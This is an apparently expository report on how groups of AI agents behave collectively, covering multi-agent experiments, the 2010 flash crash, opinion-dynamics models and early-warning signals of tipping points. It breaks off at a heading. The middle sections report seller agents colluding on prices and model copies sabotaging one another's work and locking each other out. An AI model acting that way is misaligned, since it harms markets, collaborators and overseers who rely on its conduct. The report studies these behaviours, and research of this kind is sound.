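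A shared warning can also keep a group stuck in a bad pattern. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. A daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, and the average journey took 64 minutes. When an added sentence warned that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but no group broke out of the pattern in ten runs extended to 100 rounds.

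Claude Haiku and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction without all settling on one road, and groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split. Warning only some agents led to shorter journeys than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, the average journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all warned.

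### Agents that had the same idea

In Anthropic's other examples, copies acted alike even when they had far more than two options. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly produced the same title. When a group had to create "something impressive", more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have talked to one another.

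The coincidences in names and titles are harmless. Anthropic offers them as illustrations and did not measure how often they occur. In two economic games, however, similar behaviour affected the outcome. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

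The second game had three to eight sellers with identical costs. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Competition also pushes sellers with the same costs towards the same price, so matching prices indicate collusion only if they stay well above cost. Anthropic describes the outcome as collusion but gives no price levels for the version without private messages. The sellers could also see and react to one another's prices, so they influenced one another as well as being alike.

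Similar agents can also specialise. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a shared forum. The agents built their own tools and gradually focused on different kinds of flaw. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. This gap overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and searched code outside the parts assigned to the separate agents. Within the assigned parts, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.

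### Larger teams and conflicting orders

Searching for flaws needs little cooperation, since one agent missing a flaw does not ruin another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where their changes could clash. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished code fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but much less for newer models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both completed few of them. One plausible reason for the steep fall is that the number of pairs of agents whose work could conflict rises from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80. Anthropic does not identify a critical group size.

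Two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, avoided clashes mainly by having each agent keep to its own files, so their scores do not reflect better teamwork. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The share of accepted changes therefore measures whether agents get in each other's way, and is a poor guide to the quality of what they produce.

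In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging one another's work and protecting their own. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of episodes, whereas in most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end at all. A test that recorded only the final state would not show that, in some of the episodes that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

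More capable models did not do better at everything. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts all members knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member each favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A separate experiment tested the opposite weakness, excessive trust, by having one of an agent's four sources lie. Newer models were better at working out which source to ignore. Making agents more sceptical in general would help them resist a lying source, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss a member who alone has the decisive fact.

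### The stock market on 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems overwhelming something they share predates language models. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen.

The official account comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. That afternoon, with the market already nervous, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of a US share index. The investor used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and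 sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) identifies this loop as the core of the official explanation.

Trading volume can be high even when few buyers want to keep the contracts. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A seller following a rule to sell 9% of volume would sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that trading alone.

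The limited resource was traders' willingness to hold contracts while prices fell. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the combined holdings of the short-term traders who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never exceeded 6,000 contracts. They also found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Someone who watched these traders' programs on ordinary days would therefore have learned accurately how they behaved but would not have seen the crash coming.

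At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were back near their earlier level. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. That is plausible, but CME has an interest in the claim, and nobody can rerun the day without the pause to check it. The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares went on falling afterwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% above or below the share's 2:40 price.

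The causes are still disputed. CME Group says that the large investor accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and made more than half of its sales as the market was rising again. The second claim fits the official account, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. An earlier version of the work by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* points instead to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned between markets.

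The US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain who placed large orders without intending to complete them. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* announced a 2016 settlement in which Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. According to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. His orders could have contributed to the imbalance without causing the crash. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

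### From one queue to an economy

Anthropic argues that a system is more prone to sudden collapse if its agents all make the same bet. The experiments support this for a queue, a pair of servers or a pair of roads, where researchers fixed the capacity and gave agents nearly identical instructions. That agents could bring down a whole economy this way is an inference. The 2010 crash supports it only partly, because different programs were reacting to one another through prices, and the market recovered within half an hour.

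Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The finding that nine judges were worth two votes suggests that using agents from different makers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. However, those judges were answering the same question, not competing for a resource, and nobody has measured ρ among agents that different companies have deployed for their own purposes.

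Even a measured correlation could mislead. In the server experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 45% of the time without the record of a successful request and every time with it. If such a record appeared on one occasion in a hundred, the correlation over all occasions would be only about 0.01, and a thousand agents would seem equivalent to about 76 independent ones. When the record did appear, however, all thousand would choose A and be equivalent to a single agent.

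## Calculating a group's transition from tests on single agents

In two simple cases, researchers have calculated a group's behaviour from measurements of one agent. The Curie–Weiss formula gives a margin from a measured majority force, and the mean-field equation for the naming game gives the stable conventions from a table of responses. The agents in those experiments mostly saw short lists of letters or words. The calculation is harder for agents that argue in sentences about subjects on which they have their own views.

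Tests on one agent should still reveal a lot about the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) points out that other agents reach a language model only as text in its prompt. A tester can therefore write the peers' messages, vary them one at a time and record how the agent answers. The remaining step is to calculate what happens when many such agents write one another's prompts.

### A model fitted to ten thousand groups

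The largest set of records comes from *Physics of Agents*, which El and colleagues at Stanford published in August 2026. Itkin (2026) later reanalysed the data in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*. El and colleagues ran about 10,000 groups of 32 agents on four small models. Each group spent eight rounds discussing one question with two possible answers. Forty of the questions were competition mathematics problems and twenty were political statements. In every round, each agent read short messages from its network neighbours and voted five times. Some links were friendly and some unfriendly, meaning the prompt told the agent that it tended to agree or disagree with that neighbour. The team kept only questions on which the agents' first answers were mixed, because otherwise discussion would have had nothing to change.

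They described each group with two order parameters, net opinion and conviction. An agent's opinion is the average of its five votes, from −1 to +1. Net opinion is the average of all the agents' opinions, and conviction is the average of the squared opinions. If half the agents always vote yes and the other half always vote no, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, which is polarisation. If every agent is as undecided as five votes allow, conviction is only 0.04, which is indifference. In consensus, both numbers are far from zero. Most groups began indifferent and moved towards consensus or polarisation. This movement does not depend on the exact boundaries between the three regimes, which the team set by convention so that each regime contained the same number of observations.

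To predict these changes, El and colleagues borrowed the Ising model, a description of a magnet in which each atom responds to its neighbours and not to the average of all the atoms. The probability that agent i says yes in the next round is

P = σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here s_j is +1 if neighbour j currently says yes and −1 if it says no. J_ij is +1 for a friendly link, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if there is no link. The number β sets the strength of social influence, and g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question, which the team estimated from its text and the agent's persona. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It has the same S-shape as the Curie–Weiss response curve, since σ(2u) equals ½[tanh(u) + 1].

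With a single β, the model did little better than chance in several cases because it treats an unfriendly neighbour's effect as equal and opposite to a friendly one's. Giving the two kinds of link separate weights fixed this. For GPT-4o mini on political statements, a friendly neighbour had a weight of 3.0 and an unfriendly one −0.47. An agent with no leaning and one neighbour that says yes would therefore say yes 95% of the time if the neighbour is friendly and 38% if it is unfriendly. For Gemma 3n on mathematics, the weights were 1.25 and 0.73, which give 78% and 67%, so Gemma agents followed even neighbours with whom they supposedly disagreed. Unfriendly links did not repel agents nearly as strongly as friendly links attracted them in any of the four language models, which helps explain why groups seldom stayed split.

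El and colleagues fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They used a score on which repeating each agent's last opinion earns 50%. The model scored 75% to 86% when it predicted the next round, and 61% to 77% when it generated all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone. For GPT-4o mini, it also worked on kinds of network that were not used in the fitting. A later experiment with 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave similar scores, so the approach is not limited to small or old models.

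The model predicted the overall mix of outcomes better than the outcome for a particular group. When the team sorted the runs into five types of outcome, the predicted share of each type was off by about three percentage points on mathematics and five on politics. But four runs with the same agents, network and question often ended in different types of outcome, so no model could have predicted every run correctly.

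El and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in the fitted model and found the level at which the net opinion fluctuates most, which marks the finite-size version of a transition. All the fitted groups lay on the ordered side, where indifference does not last. The team did not run real agents on the disordered side, so they showed the transition only in the fitted equations.

The main drawback for a tester is that the weights came from the groups' recorded changes of opinion, so someone had to run the groups before the model could describe them. The work shows that a compact rule governs these discussions, but not that anyone could have learned the rule by testing a single agent.

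### Accurate about agents, uncertain about the group

A rule that predicts each agent well can still mispredict the group, because its errors feed into the next round. Itkin tested this on 9,455 of the Stanford records. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 comparisons. It also improved forecasts of the group average on new questions when the results were pooled, but the size of the benefit depended on the questions and networks being forecast.

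A standard inequality shows how little individual accuracy can guarantee. Let D be the total divergence between the model and the real group, a sum with one contribution for every decision by every agent. (The sum has a further term if the agents' decisions are correlated even after taking the history into account.) If a group measurement has a range of R, the model's error in its average value is at most

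R√(D/2).

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of saying yes and the model predicts 52%. That decision adds a little under 0.001 to D. A group of 32 agents makes 256 decisions over eight rounds, so D could reach about 0.2. The net opinion runs from −1 to +1, so R is 2, and the forecast is guaranteed to be accurate only to within about ±0.6. An error of two percentage points per decision could therefore make the forecast nearly useless. The real error may be far smaller, but only a comparison with real groups can establish that.

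Itkin also found that, for agents running on Qwen, a simple two-state model fitted to the first three rounds predicted later rounds better than a more detailed network model adjusted using the same rounds.

### When a hard question looks like a tipping point

Plotting the share of groups in the Stanford records that end up correct against the share of agents that start out correct, and looking for where the curve crosses 50%, is not a reliable way to find tipping points. Makoto Fukushima of the Honda Research Institute Japan explains why in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*. On an easy question most agents start out right and most groups end up right, while on a hard one both are usually wrong, so the curve would rise even if the agents ignored one another.

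In these data, the effect of a group's starting opinions is very hard to separate from the effect of the question. Differences between questions accounted for 50% to 99.5% of the variation in starting opinions, depending on the model. Among groups that discussed the same question, the correlation between start and outcome was only 0.04 to 0.27. Groups that started with about 40% of their agents correct almost always reached the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. On one easy question, all 32 groups that started with 15% of their agents correct ended up correct. An experimenter therefore has to assign the starting opinions to locate a tipping point. This objection does not undermine the fitted model's success at predicting opinion changes.

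Fukushima also questioned El and colleagues' conclusion that neighbours with the correct answer influence an agent more than neighbours with the wrong one, and that this is why discussing mathematics tends to improve accuracy. Their fitted couplings put the ratio of the two influences between 1.16 and 1.71. Fukushima estimated it directly from the messages each agent received, allowing for the small number of questions, and found ratios between 0.90 and 1.18. For all four models, the uncertainty range included 1, which would mean no difference.

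Part of the gap comes from how the ratios were calculated. In the Stanford model, a friendly neighbour's pull has one part common to all neighbours and another that depends on whether the neighbour is right. The ratios of 1.16 to 1.71 compare only the second part. Including the common part lowers them to between 1.11 and 1.17, which is within Fukushima's range of uncertainty for three of the four models. The records are therefore consistent with either a modest advantage for correct agents or none. El and colleagues' revised paper of 9 September 2026 repeats the original conclusion and does not discuss the reanalysis, which may have appeared later.

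### From one agent's answers to a fold

Fukushima then tried to predict a group's transition from an agent that had never been in a group, which the Stanford study had not done. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B. In 31,824 separate queries, it gave a snap judgement on a claim about the climate after reading up to twelve messages. Fukushima randomly varied how many messages supported each side, the order of the messages and the labels of the answers.

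Suppose the agent reads k messages, of which l support the correct answer. The chance that it answers correctly was close to

σ(h + a·l − b·(k − l)),

where a and b are the weights of a correct and an incorrect message. The term h, which Fukushima calls the field, is the agent's leaning before it has read anything. Averaged over the 17 claims used for calibration, h was 0.73, a was 0.42 and b was 0.57. The weights in fact shrink as the inbox fills. A correct message had a weight of 2.11 when it was the only one and 0.23 when it was one of twelve.

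The next step goes from the agent to the group. Let x be the share of agents that are currently correct, and assume that each message an agent reads comes from a correct agent with probability x. The expected share in the next round is

F(x) = Σ_l C(k, l) x^l (1 − x)^(k−l) σ(h + a·l − b·(k − l)),

where C(k, l) counts the ways to choose l messages out of k. The formula takes every possible inbox, multiplies its probability by the chance of a correct answer, and adds up the results. The full version also averages over agents that read different numbers of messages. Wherever F(x) = x, the group stays where it is on average.

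Fukushima's approximation to this map, with the average weights, gives the following states:

| Messages each agent reads | Share correct in the wrong consensus | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 8 | 3% | 45% |
| 7 | 8% | 38% |
| 6 | does not exist | does not exist |

When each agent reads eight messages, the group moves towards the wrong consensus if fewer than 45% of its agents start out correct, and towards the right one if more than 45% do. As the agents read fewer messages, the wrong consensus and this tipping point approach each other. At about 6.4 messages they meet, near a share of 21% correct, and both vanish, which mathematicians call a fold. The wrong consensus's basin of attraction disappears with them, as the outer valleys of the second Landau landscape do when r passes 0.25. Reading less helps here because it gives more influence to the agent's own leaning,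 which favoured the correct answer on the calibration claims.

On 23 August 2026, before running any groups, Fukushima predicted in a time-stamped file that a group of 32 would be unable to reach the wrong consensus once its agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others.

### Why the prediction failed

The group experiment had about 1,400 runs of eight rounds each, with assigned starting opinions. Most runs tested the registered prediction, using four climate claims. A program controlled how many messages each agent read, with averages ranging from about four to about ten. The correct side won fewer than half of the runs under every condition. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out correct, it won only 28% to 45% of the time.

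Under the registered criterion, fewer than 20% of the groups that started with at most a quarter of their agents correct should have ended in a wrong consensus once the agents read little enough. The rate fell as the agents read less, but only from 98% to 75%.

To find the fault, Fukushima put every inbox from the group runs back through the measured formula. The message weights were accurate, but the field, meaning the agent's leaning before any message, was wrong. The field corresponded to a 72% chance of a correct answer on the average calibration claim, but to between 54% and 63% on the four claims that the groups discussed.

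This difference matters when an inbox of eight messages is evenly divided. At that length, a correct message has a weight of 0.31 and an incorrect one 0.51, so four of each give a net push of 0.80 towards the wrong answer. The average calibration claim has a field of 0.94, which overcomes this push and gives a 53% chance of a correct answer. The four discussed claims have fields of 0.16 to 0.55, which are too weak to overcome it and give a 35% to 44% chance. An evenly divided group would therefore drift towards the truth on the average calibration claim and away from it on the discussed claims.

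Incorrect messages had more weight because of how the claims were worded. The calibration claims were nearly all false, so the incorrect messages were the ones affirming them, and affirming messages were more persuasive to Llama 3.1 8B. When Fukushima rewrote the four claims to deny what they had asserted, the share of agents that ended up correct rose from between 0% and 43% to between 98% and 100%.

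When the formula includes each claim's own field, it gives only a wrong consensus for three of the four claims at every reading level tested. This matches most of the observed results, but the explanation was made after they were known.

Even with the right fields, the test would have had a second flaw, because it ran for only eight rounds. A fold describes where a group ends up given unlimited time, and a group close to a fold moves slowly. With six messages per agent, the table has no wrong consensus. Yet if 4 of 32 agents start out correct, the map raises the correct share by only about two percentage points a round, to 28% after eight rounds. Fukushima counted anything up to 40% as a wrong consensus, so this group would have failed the test while moving toward the right answer. In an eight-round simulation with the original field, the rate of wrong consensus did not fall below 20% until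 the agents read well under 6.4 messages.

However, the slow movement cannot explain the whole failure. At the lowest reading level, the same simulation gave a wrong-consensus rate of 0.1%, but the observed rate was 75%.

Small changes to the prompt can also make such calculations depend on details that did not matter before. In a second version, one added line told the agent its own current answer. Without that line, the predicted fold was near six messages whether or not the weights shrank as the inbox filled. With the line, the predicted fold was still near six if the weights were constant, but near three if they shrank. A tester who assumed constant weights because this made no difference in the first version would have been badly wrong about the second.

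### Fifteen conditions out of sixteen

The same procedure worked much better on another model, Qwen3 8B. Fukushima measured single agents on twenty new claims, chose eight of them by a rule fixed in advance, and ran 256 groups at two reading levels. For each of the 16 combinations of claim and reading level, the calculation predicted whether the group had one possible consensus or two, and where any tipping point lay. It got the number of possible consensuses right in 15 cases. In the eleven cases where groups split between two outcomes, the predicted tipping points differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.04. The one wrong prediction was close, since it put a tipping point at 9% correct and the lowest start tested was 6%.

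Two things weaken this success. Fukushima computed the reported predictions from single-agent data alone, but settled on the final estimation method after the groups had run, so they are not strictly predictions, unlike the failed one. Also, none of the twenty candidate claims had the wrong consensus as its main outcome, so the test could not show whether the procedure can detect the most dangerous case, in which a group goes wrong from every starting point.

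No experiment has yet shown the fold itself, where a wrong consensus disappears at a calculated reading level. The Qwen groups' tipping points did shift as the agents read less, which is what happens on the way to a fold. It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. Llama 3.3 70B, tested only as a single agent, showed no sign of the preference for affirming messages that had determined the outcome in the smaller Llama's groups.

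### Two in ten is not twenty in a hundred

The prediction failed because it used one claim's field for another. A similar mistake is possible with an agent's position in a network. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied networks of 1,000 agents running on the small model Mistral 7B. A few randomly chosen agents shared a political post at the start. Each of the other agents saw the post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too.

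An agent's response depended on how many contacts it had, even when the same proportion had shared. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that saw 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini therefore measured f(m, k), the probability of sharing when m of k contacts have shared, for nearly every k up to 155.

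An agent gets another chance to share whenever another contact does, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if the three chances are 10%, 20% and 30%, the probability that the agent has shared by the end of them is about 50%. Baumann and Starnini used this formula in a mean-field theory of networks to predict how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to reach half of the agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations that queried the model at every decision.

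This agreement is not very surprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so f describes them completely. It is more informative that the calculation failed badly when it left out the number of contacts. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, between 6% and 15% of the agents had to start sharing before a post took off. A calculation that averaged the response over all the numbers of contacts in the network predicted that a post would take off from almost any start. This average gave each rare, easily persuaded hub as much weight as the typical agent with three to five contacts. Other ways of averaging reduced the error but did not remove it.

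Measuring an agent in a single large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, worked no better for these networks. The calculation predicted that every post would spread from even the smallest start if it applied the measured response to the proportion of contacts who had shared the post, but hardly any spread if it used the number who had shared it. Even a simple average could overestimate or underestimate the spread. On a network where most agents had few contacts, averaging missed a large cascade of a post about gun rights, because agents with three contacts were unusually willing to share that post after seeing one other agent share it.

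The full measurement took about two million queries for each post. One run of the network with hubs needs at most about 6,000, since an agent decides no more than once for each contact. A tester could therefore run the real group more than 300 times with the same number of queries. The measurement saves queries only when the tester wants to examine many networks or starting conditions, because the calculation needs no further queries once the measurement is done.

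### Could some outcomes be incalculable?

The obstacles so far have been practical, such as a field measured on the wrong claim, but there are also arguments that certain collective outcomes cannot be calculated from the parts at all. Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022), a pattern is weakly emergent if a model built only on the known small-scale mechanisms can predict it, and strongly emergent if no such model can explain or predict it. The tipping points of the Qwen groups are weakly emergent in this sense. The best-known definition of weak emergence, by the philosopher Mark Bedau, is stricter and requires that the pattern can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

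Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after a million steps faster than working through all million. His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Rule 110 is therefore irreducible, because a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for every computation.

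Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people rarely need every detail. They looked for ways to group cells into blocks and describe each block by a simpler symbol, so that the blocks follow a rule of their own. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and called a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell remains 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends, so its length is enough to predict when it will disappear.

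The reply is sound, but it shows less than some accounts claim. Rule 146 looks complicated, but nobody has proved it irreducible. For rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, Israeli and Goldenfeld found only a trivial simplification to a predictable rule. The simplified version records whether a block shows the pattern 01010, which rule 110 never produces, so the answer is always no after the start. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) overstates this result when it describes rule 110 as becoming a much simpler, predictable system. A system with irreducible details can still have a predictable summary, but the summary a tester cares about may not be predictable.

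The evidence for groups of agents is encouraging. The Stanford model overestimated how often individual agents switched back and forth between answers, but these errors largely cancelled out, and its forecast of how the groups would end up was off by only a few percentage points.

*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proves an apparently stronger limit. Even the average magnetisation of some Ising models is undecidable, meaning that no general method can calculate it from the interactions between neighbours. The proof concerns the lowest-energy state of infinite grids built from one repeating block.

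Gu and colleagues prove this by building a computer out of a magnet. They design small blocks of atoms whose lowest-energy state performs a logical operation, with the input along one edge and the output along the opposite one. They then tile the grid with these blocks so that each layer holds the next step of a cellular automaton that can run any program. Special blocks turn almost entirely to 0 or almost entirely to 1 depending on the result, so the overall magnetisation reveals it. A general method for calculating the magnetisation would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do that.

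### The limits on a group of fifty

The undecidability proof requires an infinite grid, so it does not apply to any group that someone could deploy. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists regard every finite system as computable, but they answer that physicists still need ideas such as phase transitions, which are exact only for infinite systems. That is a fair reason for physicists to care about the result, but a tester with fifty agents and a fixed number of rounds can always find out what happens by simulating them. Even for infinite grids, the proof shows only that no single method works for all of them, and many particular grids are easy to solve.

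For finite groups, the remaining problem is computing time. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite grids with NP-complete problems on finite ones, for which the time needed by every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the system. A group of 32 agents with two opinions has about four billion possible states, and a group of 100 has about 10³⁰. For some patterns of friendly and hostile links, finding the arrangement with the least social pressure could be infeasible. But noisy agents do not search for the best arrangement. A tester wants to know where they tend to go from a given start, and simulating that takes computing time roughly proportional to the number of agents, messages and rounds.

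A group's behaviour may also be irreducible in practice. The successful calculations all replaced the language model with something that needs much less compute, such as a formula with a few weights or a table of probabilities. This was possible because a few numbers could describe each agent's situation. They may not be enough for an agent that remembers weeks of work and writes long messages. In that case, only the model itself would accurately describe the agent's responses, and calculating the group's behaviour would mean running the group.

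Even where a summary exists, its errors matter most near a transition. In the theory used by Baumann and Starnini, suppose that wrongly predicting that an agent shares leads on average to G wrong predictions about its contacts. The mistakes add up, like the adopters in an outbreak that dies out, to 1/(1 − G) times the original error. That factor is 100 when G is 0.99 and grows without limit as G approaches 1, the tipping point. A measurement accurate enough to show that a group is far from a transition may therefore be too rough to show which side of a nearby transition it is on.

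## Warning signs before a transition

If measurements of single agents are too rough to show how close a group is to a transition, a tester can watch the group itself. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern that physicists call critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) draws on work from several fields to suggest that similar warning signals appear in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. A tester can look for these signals without a model of the agents, using only a record of how the group's order parameter fluctuates.

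### Why fluctuations grow

Let x be the distance between the order parameter and its resting value. The group's own dynamics pull x back at a rate λ, so a deviation shrinks by a factor of exp(−λt) in t rounds. Meanwhile chance pushes x around and adds σ² to its variance every round. Because variance is a squared quantity, the pull reduces it at the rate 2λ. The two effects balance when 2λ times the variance equals σ², which gives

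variance = σ²/2λ.

Two observations taken a time Δt apart have a correlation of exp(−λΔt). On average, this is the fraction of the first deviation that remains at the second observation. If λ falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the correlation approaches one.

In the Curie–Weiss model of majority copying, a small lead m in a divided group changes at an average rate of (β − 1)m, so λ is 1 − β and reaches zero at the transition, where β = 1. The table applies the formulas to 1,000 agents. The typical lead is the standard deviation of the difference between the two sides' votes.

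| Majority force β | Recovery rate λ | Rounds for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Typical lead | Correlation between successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 votes | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 45 votes | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 votes | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, the variance rises tenfold and the lead rises by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). The group stays evenly split on average, so someone who tracked only the average vote would see no change.

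The naming game also has recovery rates, which are the eigenvalues that Flint et al. calculated, with the sign reversed. A very large GPT-4o group that agrees on "African" recovers at a rate of 0.92, while a Llama group that agrees on "short" recovers at only 0.07. At that lower rate, a deviation from the agreed word takes about 14 encounters per agent to shrink to 37% of its original size. Of these two groups, only the Llama group later abandoned its word without an outside push.

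### Timing a group's recovery

A tester can disturb the group deliberately instead of waiting for a chance disturbance. Suppose 1,000 agents are evenly split and the tester switches 100 of them to the other side, creating a lead of 200 votes. Ten rounds later, about 70 votes of that lead remain if β is 0.9, and one or two if β is 0.5. Random fluctuations of roughly 90 votes would hide this difference in a single run, but averaging 25 runs reduces the error to about 20 votes.

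The push must be large enough to stand out from the noise but small enough to leave the group in the same basin of attraction. If it is too large, the test measures a takeover by a committed minority instead. Software agents suit this method better than lakes or forests because a tester can restore the same starting state and repeat the push as often as the budget allows.

### What the method needs

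The formulas assume that the control parameter hardly changes while the group recovers. This assumption is hardest to meet near the transition, where it matters most, because recovery takes longer there.

They also depend on the noise being too weak to throw the group out of its regime early. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) calls this a "race against the clock", because the expected wait for a chance jump gets shorter as the threshold approaches. In the second Landau landscape, for example, the recovery rate in the middle valley is proportional to r, and the outer valleys become the deepest at r ≈ 0.19. If a noisy group jumps at that point, its variance has risen only about fivefold since r = 1, instead of growing without limit as r approaches 0.

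Slow recovery also makes the variance harder to measure, because successive observations repeat much of the same information. Over T rounds, the relative error in the estimated variance is about √(2/(λT)). For one group observed over a hundred rounds, the error is about 14% when λ is 1 and 45% when λ is 0.1. At the lower rate, a tester could not reliably detect a doubling of the variance from one run of that length. Many of the experiments on language-model groups lasted a hundred rounds or fewer, but a tester can match the precision of a longer run by combining many short runs of the same group.

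Finally, the tester has to record a quantity that slows down before the transition, and it can be hard to tell which quantities do when the group is a network.

### Jumps without slowing down

A group can leave a metastable state by chance while every parameter stays constant. The simulated traffic that jammed after 26 hours had a fixed density, so λ had not changed and there was no slowing down to detect.

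The ecologist John Drake suggested that such jumps might be predictable, because variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between successive observations) often rise just before them. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) simulated a system with only one stable state in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. The system had no other regime to jump to, but they selected the runs in which it happened to stray unusually far, by about 3.6 standard deviations. Variance and autocorrelation rose in those runs too. To stray that far against the pull back to its stable state, a system needs a quick series of steps in the same direction, which shows up as high autocorrelation and variance. The rise therefore indicates that an excursion is already under way, and most excursions end with a return to the stable state. The rise is also brief, because an excursion's duration grows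 only with the logarithm of its size, whereas the wait for one grows exponentially with the square of its size.

The method also fails when conditions change suddenly. If an operator replaces a model that has β = 0.5 with one that has β = 1.5, the recovery rate of an evenly split group immediately drops from 0.5 to −0.5. Months of monitoring before the change would have shown a steady 0.5. The same is true of a new prompt, or of 35 stubborn agents joining at once. Operators of AI agents usually make changes in steps like these, so the slow drift that the theory was built for may be the exception. A tester can instead measure the recovery rate under the new conditions before the change goes live.

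### Signals without a transition

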